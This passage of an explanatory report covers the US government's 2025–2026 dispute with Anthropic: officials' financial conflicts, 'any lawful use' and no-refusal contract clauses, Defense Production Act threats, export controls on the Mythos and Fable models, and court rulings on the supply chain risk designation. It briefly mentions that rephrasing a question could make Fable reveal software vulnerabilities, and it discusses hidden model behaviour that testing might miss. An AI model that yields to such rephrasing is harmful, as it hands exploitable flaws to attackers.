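Michael is a different case because he handled much of the dispute himself. The Department of War's *Emil Michael* describes him as chief technology officer, in charge of research, development and prototyping across the department. He exchanged drafts with Amodei for three months and wrote the March memorandum that called Anthropic a threat. If any official's investments could have affected the dispute, his are the most likely to have done so.

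He signed an ethics agreement on March 20, 2025, promising to sell a long list of assets within 90 days of Senate confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). They included shares in Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Google's owner, Alphabet, as well as an interest in a fund run by Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The Senate confirmed him in May, so the sales were due before the talks with Anthropic began.

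The agreement let him keep other technology investments. He resigned from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, but could keep stock in it. He could also keep a stake in Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips, and cryptocurrency tokens from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. In exchange, he promised to stay out of matters affecting these interests unless he got a waiver or qualified for an exemption.

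That promise follows a criminal statute that bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. For example, an official who owns shares in a tyre company could help set the army's overall budget, but could not choose between that company and a competitor.

The agreement doesn't name OpenAI, Anthropic or Musk's xAI, although IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that Michael had an interest in xAI worth about $1 million when he took office. He may have held it through one of his private investment companies, whose holdings the agreement doesn't list. Either way, he would have had the same duty to stay out of matters affecting xAI.

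Michael had a stake in xAI during the December 4, 2025 call with Anthropic. He received a certificate of divestiture on December 18, and still had the stake when the Pentagon reached an agreement with xAI on December 22. He sold his shares on January 9, more than six weeks before the ultimatum. Also on January 9, Hegseth ordered the lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, though no public evidence connects the order to the sale.

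IBTimes UK put his gain at $24 million, but that is probably the maximum. Disclosure forms give ranges, and his sale was between $5 million and $25 million. The $24 million seems to be the top of that range minus the original $1 million. The actual gain could be as low as about $4 million, still a large profit for less than a year in office. Much of it may have come from the general rise in the value of AI companies.

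The Pentagon says Michael followed the rules. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on what he did in December. He could have left the xAI agreement entirely to colleagues. The talks with Anthropic are less clear-cut. At that stage the Pentagon was trying to keep Claude under new terms, which would not obviously have helped xAI. But Michael also wanted more suppliers on the classified networks, and xAI was the first rival to sign for classified work.

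In March, Jacobin carried *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026), a report on Michael's financial disclosures by the Lever, an investigative news site. According to the report, he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic and might have an incentive to steer contracts to certain firms. The filings establish that he had investments in the industry he was dealing with, but not that he acted on them, and some facts fit poorly with the theory that he did. The lawful-use clause applied to every supplier. OpenAI, which Trump said had taken over Anthropic's former role, does not appear among Michael's listed holdings, and he had agreed to sell his shares in Google's parent.

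An independent investigation could settle more of this, but the offices that would usually investigate are now weaker. ProPublica notes that Trump fired 17 inspectors general early in his term and removed the head of the Office of Government Ethics.

### A dealmaker at the Pentagon

The claim that executives brought business methods into government comes partly from the administration itself. At Feinberg's confirmation hearing, a supporter said that Feinberg had spent his whole career "fixing things" and that running a large firm qualified him to run the Pentagon, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. Michael told senators in written testimony, which ExecutiveGov (2025) quoted, that he would look for chances to apply practices he had used in the private sector. He was writing about faster innovation, not about how to handle a supplier's refusal.

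Michael was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) described him as an aggressive dealmaker when the company was fighting governments for the right to operate. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that he has called himself "one of the best deal guys".

Some of his conduct towards Anthropic fits that reputation, especially his "very close" email the day after Hegseth signed the designation. He would have had little reason to keep revising Anthropic's contract if he believed the company endangered national security, but good reason to continue if he saw the designation as leverage.

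But the most aggressive moves came from Trump and from Hegseth, a former soldier and television presenter. Michael's background also includes more than business roles like his job at Uber. Earlier in his career he was a special assistant to the secretary of defense and led projects in Iraq, and he could have learned there that suppliers do not tell the military how to use what it buys. It is also hard to judge whether he acted out of habit, because Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and nobody knows how he would have treated a second company that refused.

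The officials' ordinary duties explain the demand itself fairly well. Hegseth's order covered all AI suppliers, and Michael's case against supplier restrictions also persuaded CDR Salamander, who has a military background. A career official with no investments and no history at Uber might well have asked for the same clause.

Duty is a much weaker explanation for the punishment, because a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally goes elsewhere. Michael's remaining investments don't explain it well either, because the measures went far beyond what was needed to move contracts to a competitor. Bargaining habits may explain the threat, but once Anthropic had refused, carrying it out made a deal harder to reach. Political hostility is a fourth possibility. Trump's post about a "woke" company suggests this, and Sacks had publicly attacked Anthropic four months earlier.

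### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar", an adviser who helped shape the president's policy but could not himself sign or cancel a Pentagon contract. He served as a special government employee, a status meant for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. In a letter released in September 2025, lawmakers questioned whether he had exceeded that limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They noted that only this status allowed him to keep working for, and being paid by, Craft Ventures while in government. By July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

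Sacks's potential conflicts were broader than Michael's, and the White House approved them openly. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* reports that the White House gave him two waivers in 2025, one in March for his crypto investments and one in June for AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" because they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. The argument for granting them is that the government wanted advice from someone who knew the industry, and nearly anyone who does will own part of it.

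Sacks sold some of the most relevant holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. He said on his podcast that he sold xAI in February or March 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest and had also given up a stake in the chip company Groq, according to Haider (2026), in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so selling it removed a reason for him to want Anthropic to do well. Craft's remaining investments include Anduril, a defence contractor, and Replit, an AI coding startup. It isn't obvious how either would fare if Anthropic lost government business. A coding startup might compete with Claude, build its product on it, or both.

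In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to one's own advantage, for example by backing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

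Amodei answered about a week later in a public statement. He said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that it had praised much of Trump's plan for AI. He pointed out that the California safety act Anthropic supported exempted smaller companies, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also cited the company's work for the Pentagon as a sign of cooperation with the administration, though the talks that would end that work were just beginning.

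The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, but a more careful version is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one added less work for Anthropic than for a large rival that had none. Other states might also copy the California act and leave out the exemption. These facts don't settle Anthropic's motive, because a company that sincerely believed in such rules would also adopt them early and then ask for them to be made compulsory. Sacks is open to a similar suspicion, because he said he was defending startups and his firm owned stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

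The quarrel was about state legislation, not weapons or surveillance. It shows that Sacks, a senior White House adviser, distrusted Anthropic's motives well before the Pentagon talks collapsed. His view may have made other officials more willing to see the two limits as a bid for power, but this is conjecture. The published emails and the court's account attribute none of the main steps against Anthropic to him.

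## What other levers did the US government use?

The supply chain risk designation applied to one company. Over the same months, the government also rewrote its contract terms for AI suppliers in general, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, arranged for its agencies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and then restricted access to a later version of it. The court records and legal commentary on these measures concern only the United States, so they can't show whether another government has put similar pressure on a developer.

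### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

The first new contract term was about politics. In July 2025 Trump signed what became known as the "woke AI" order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as preventing the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The next month the General Services Administration (GSA) added Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its purchasing arm, said the agency was looking for "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A rule like this affects how a developer trains its model, but not its usage policy. It evidently did not stop the government from buying Claude in 2025.

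In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth added usage policies to the things the Pentagon would not accept, writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. On its face, this covers contracts with resellers such as Palantir as well as with developers.

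Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a military use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

The memo also gave the department's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion in purchasing. The office also had to arrange for the military to get suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, another primary criterion. The 30-day deadline leaves little time for the testing that the Pentagon and cloud companies do before anyone uses a new model. Hegseth seems to have accepted this risk knowingly, since he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

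The department had not released its standard wording when the law blog LexBlog discussed the memo, and it is unclear whether it has since. The wording matters because the meaning of "any lawful use" can depend on the sentences around it.

### The civilian version, and how it shrank

On March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA proposed a similar clause for its own contracts. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) noted that GSA had already ended Anthropic's agreement to supply all three branches of government. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under its terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden a company's terms of service wherever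 the two conflicted.

The no-refusal rule went further than the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic, which concerned what the contract allowed. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) pointed out that the rule would restrict filters and other guardrails that work while a model is answering. Suppose a benefits office asked a model to guess from social media posts which claimants were lying, and the model declined because of its developer's policy. The office could complain or buy another model under an ordinary contract, but under the March draft its supplier might have been in breach until someone changed the filter or retrained the model.

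The draft would also have affected developers that had never signed a government contract. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, under click-through terms the seller cannot negotiate. The seller would have had to certify that the model's developer complied with the whole clause. Companies in the catalogue would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place, and a false certification could have exposed them to triple damages under federal fraud law. Many worried customers would then have asked the developer to change its terms.

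Contractors objected, and GSA gave way on most of this. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with the revision of June 17. The revision dropped the lawful-use licence and the no-refusal rule. It allowed the government to use a model only for the purposes in the contract, and only through features the supplier already sold. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in its comments on the revision (PSC, 2026).

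The June revision was stricter about bias, though. It required suppliers to ensure that their models were free of ideological manipulation, where the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to keep them that way. GSA could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal unless it acted against the supplier. Developers could not know which refusals the tests would count as bias, so they would have had a reason to loosen their safeguards on any subject that might look political.

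GSA dropped that duty too in the final clause, issued on September 28. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), suppliers must now make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on October 19 and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into or comes out of the model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes rules on data, human oversight and foreign control, and mentions no lawful-use licence. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules and says a formal rulemaking will follow, so the terms could change again.

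The demand that Anthropic refused did not become a standard term for civilian agencies. This may be partly because GSA buys from thousands of contractors who resell other companies' models and could not have complied, while the Pentagon negotiates directly with a handful of developers.

### The June presidential memorandum

In June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report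 it to the White House within 30 days.

It is unclear whether a usage policy breaks this rule. On a narrow reading, the rule forbids only remote off switches and secret changes. Claude on the Pentagon's networks would comply, because Anthropic cannot alter or disable it there. On a broad reading, a contractual right to end service after a forbidden use is also a way to "prevent use", so any enforceable limit would break the rule. The agencies that want the limits removed would be the first to decide which reading applies, though their decision could then be challenged in court.

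Trump also told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* cites the surveillance provision as one sign of a more careful approach. The provision does little to address Amodei's complaint that too much surveillance is lawful.

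### Could the government compel a developer?

Unlike contract rules, the Defense Production Act can bind a company that doesn't want government business. Hegseth threatened to use the Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, at the February 24 meeting. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two powers in the part of the Act that Hegseth probably had in mind. One lets the government require a supplier to fill its orders before anyone else's, and agencies use it regularly. The other lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Governments have hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, apart from the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have said little about how far it goes.

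The government's power to demand Claude without its usage limits would depend on whether that counts as the same product or a new one. The government could argue that it is the same product, since the Pentagon would receive identical software on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers no one Claude without them. The regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its established terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

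Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the government had a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad. Anthropic's own practice could help either side. It had given the Pentagon looser terms, which suggests that the terms can be separated from the model, but it had kept the two limits in every version.

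Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest US military court, has noted that some agencies believe the Act lets them order products that a company doesn't normally make. He thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has lately been sceptical of officials who claim very large powers under vague statutes, which supports his argument. But the Act's wording gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

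Rozenshtein compared a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act grants at least some power to compel production. Anthropic could also argue that choosing how to train a model is like editing a publication, so a retraining order would violate its free speech rights by forcing it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some decisions about what an algorithm displays, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

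Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, objected more strongly. They called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, because it would have forced a private company to redesign its product's safety features. Their description fits an order to retrain the model, but Heck's undisputed account of the meeting describes a narrower demand, that Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon would have had little need for retraining to get that, since the two limits existed only in the contract.

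The government does not appear to have used the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had "apparently dropped" the idea in favour of the designation and the government-wide ban, and the court's account of what followed includes no order under the Act. In the closest precedent for AI, the Biden administration used a different part of the Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, a move Republicans called overreach.

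Anthropic refused, but the threat might have worked even with a doubtful legal basis. Ignoring an order under the Act is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary block. Getting one can take days, during which the military would have the model on its own terms. Baker observed that having the power available is sometimes enough to get results "without invoking the law".

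Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A House bill would extend them by five years and amend the Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of a stopgap spending bill (2026) also included a section extending the Act. Trump signed the stopgap in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). A future administration that tried a compulsory order would still face the questions that nobody litigated in February.

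### The talks about Mythos

While the Pentagon was planning to remove Claude, other parts of the government were taking an interest in Mythos. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in cyber defence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic later gave government partners access and helped to secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. The court also cited news reports that the White House budget office was writing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it.

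If those reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting an Anthropic model in the same month that the rest of the department had orders to get rid of Anthropic's models.

Judge Lin counted the talks against the government. In his March memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic was a hostile company whose software might contain backdoors, and the government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work with such a company on sensitive projects. Officials may have seen less danger in using Mythos to look for software flaws than in building Claude into military operations, where a dispute over terms might interrupt a mission. That would be a reasonable distinction, but it implies only that Anthropic was an awkward supplier, a much milder charge than sabotage.

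According to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, Trump told CNBC after Amodei's April 17 meeting at the White House that Anthropic was "shaping up" and could "be of great use". "Shaping up" sounds like praise for a company that had improved its behavior. The court's account of the talks includes no offer from officials to end the blacklisting if Anthropic gave up the two limits. Mythos also gave Anthropic bargaining power, because agencies that wanted the model had a reason to argue for a settlement.

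### The June export control

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The department can use such a letter to require a particular company to get a licence for certain exports without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or give any foreign person access to them. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to access to them.

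Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, probably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

The reported cause was Amazon's discovery that rephrasing a question could make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) found that experts disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that taking the models offline would hurt defenders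 as well as attackers, and complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quoted his explanation, which cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means controlled technology reaching people who shouldn't have it. The word "now" implies that something had changed since June 12. Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington to argue its case, but Lutnick did not say what had changed.

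Commerce wanted to restrict access to a model, the opposite of the Pentagon's push for fewer limits on how it could use one. In a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Commerce's letter to a single company fell far short of such a process.

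It can also hurt a developer very quickly. The designation came after months of argument and left Anthropic's ordinary commercial products on sale, while the June letter took its two newest models away from every customer at once. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. Ten days before the letter, Trump had set up a voluntary system for developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. A developer that has seen a rival suddenly lose its best products may feel it has little choice but to take part.

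Nobody has shown a link between the export control and the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed the control, posting two days later that "every passing day proves" he had been right to expel Anthropic. The Pentagon used the occasion to announce that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Both reactions came after the letter, so they are poor evidence of why Lutnick signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) covers both episodes and, according to MeriTalk, examines the Commerce order as a separate action.

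Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 is the best reason for suspicion. If rival models could find the same flaws, the danger of the flaws doesn't explain why Commerce acted against Anthropic. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the published accounts do not mention any request to change the usage policy. An administration that wanted to force Anthropic to drop the two limits would have had good reason to keep the models offline longer.

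## Did the courts find the blacklisting lawful?

One court struck down part of the blacklisting, and another upheld a different part. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. On August 27, Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled that the first designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic were all illegal. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

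The two readings of the statutes can both be correct, because Congress defined "supply chain risk" differently in each statute. The free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile, because the judges reached opposite conclusions about one official's reasons for decisions he made on the same day.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of a later law that also covers other federal agencies. The wording in this table comes from the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

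| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| Core of the definition | "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | The possibility that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology |
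| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for sensitive national security systems | Excluding a supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the types of exclusion the agency may use |
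| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of the alternatives the secretary considered | Not an issue in the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

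In section 3252, the older law, "adversary" suggests an enemy and "subvert" suggests secrecy. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for that law described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 covers "any person" and ends with the looser verb "manipulate". If an American company openly sold the army a mapping program that would not plot routes through hospital grounds, nobody would call the company an adversary, so section 3252 would not apply. It is less clear whether the company would "manipulate" the program under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit had to decide a very similar question about Claude.

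Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic had to file two separate suits, both on March 9. Hegseth had used the urgency exception to skip advance notice. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it received a notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

### The Michael memorandum

On March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the section 3252 designation, Michael completed the government's four-page justification for it. He argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also made four specific claims, which Lin compared with the government's own file and sworn statements from Anthropic.

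First, Michael warned of back doors. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The file describes no technical means of doing this, and Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model went unanswered. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions. The Pentagon was also auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

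Michael's second concern was "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed Claude model does not change, and the Pentagon tests any replacement first, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks. The government's lawyers then argued that a future model might contain a hidden flaw that these tests would miss. This is a reasonable technical worry, because testing cannot prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so it could not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only Anthropic.

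Third, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. His only evidence was the disputed remark on the December call about phoning for an exception.

Finally, Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon's position in public, so this claim has more factual support than the other three. It was also the most damaging one to put in writing, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government and he had listed such criticism among the reasons for a penalty.

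### The March injunction

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She wrote that the government's conduct was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. The injunction suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose other suppliers by ordinary legal means.

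By then the government had already narrowed what it said the designation meant. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances from Justice Department lawyers that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. These assurances are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's post, which banned "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

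The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The injunction did not affect the section 4713 designation, which stayed in force throughout.

### Lin's ruling on retaliation

In August Lin granted summary judgment on most of Anthropic's claims, deciding them without a trial because nobody disputed the important facts. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech.

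The government argued that the parties were negotiating a contract and that no speech was at issue. Lin disagreed, writing that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of great public importance when it explained its two limits to officials and the public. She did not hold that the limits themselves were speech, so her ruling protects a developer that argues for its usage policy but does not necessarily protect the policy itself.

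The government did not deny that its measures would deter people from speaking. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. She also noticed that officials had announced the punishment on social media before beginning the formal process. That sequence makes more sense as a warning to other companies than as a way to deal with a saboteur.

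The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only after it refused their contract terms. The timing supports this argument more than Lin acknowledged. She stressed that the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but they also came on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Hegseth had already told Anthropic privately that refusing would lead to the designation.

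Other facts favour Anthropic. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and the government's file contains no mention of a supply chain risk until after the quarrel became public. In one filing, the government wrote that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic. That inference seems too strong given Hegseth's ultimatum, but the filing weakens the claim that only the contract mattered. The refusal and the publicity probably both played a part. If so, the burden of proof matters a great deal, and at this stage it was on the government.

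Courts allow the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer, and weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract. She added that the government would have failed the lenient test too, since it had shown no security need for such broad measures. At the hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

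### Lin's other rulings

Anthropic also won on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away certain rights. Damage to a reputation does not trigger this guarantee on its own, but it can when combined with the loss of a legal right. The government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and removed its right to compete for federal work, without telling it the factual basis. Lin thought advance notice would also have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained at once that it has no access to deployed models. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

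She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking difficult questions or being stubborn about a contract. If it did, the secretary could use the designation against any company he found hard to trust.

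Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discusses one. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and accept Anthropic's offer to help with the move. The government argued that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules offered ways to handle it.

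Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not claim that the regulation had changed. Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons looked like a pretext. She found further support in Michael's "very close" email of March 4 but said she would have reached the same result without it.

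The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government admitted that no statute authorised it and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this argument and read the order literally. Hegseth had never withdrawn it, law firms were warning their clients about it, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving contracts to companies that complied.

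Anthropic lost some of its claims. It argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. Its claim under a law against unauthorised agency sanctions succeeded against nine agencies, including the Pentagon and the Treasury. The claim failed against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because it was not clear that their steps were final. Anthropic lost every claim against four bodies that had taken no part in the blacklisting, including the Federal Reserve Board.

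### The D.C. Circuit's first decision

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the judges considered it. On April 8, in a first order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), all three judges refused. They compared the harm to each side without saying whether the designation was lawful. They described Anthropic's harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during the ongoing war with Iran.

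The judges cited two remarks by Amodei as evidence that the financial damage to Anthropic might be limited. He had publicly reassured customers that the designation would not affect the vast majority of them, and he had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was now second in the app store. The judges still accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover.

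The judges thought that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier. That is not obvious, because the Pentagon could still have used ordinary contract decisions to stop buying Claude, as Lin's injunction allowed. A suspension would have burdened the military by making it harder to keep Claude out of contractors' work, but perhaps less than the judges suggested.

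The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and agreed to hear the case quickly. They also told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a question that would be central to the final ruling.

Outside groups overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. Those who filed briefs on its side included former military leaders, retired judges, Catholic theologians, OpenAI and Google employees, and a group of investors. The only outside brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's argument that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk in wartime even if it does not intend sabotage.

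### The majority's reasoning

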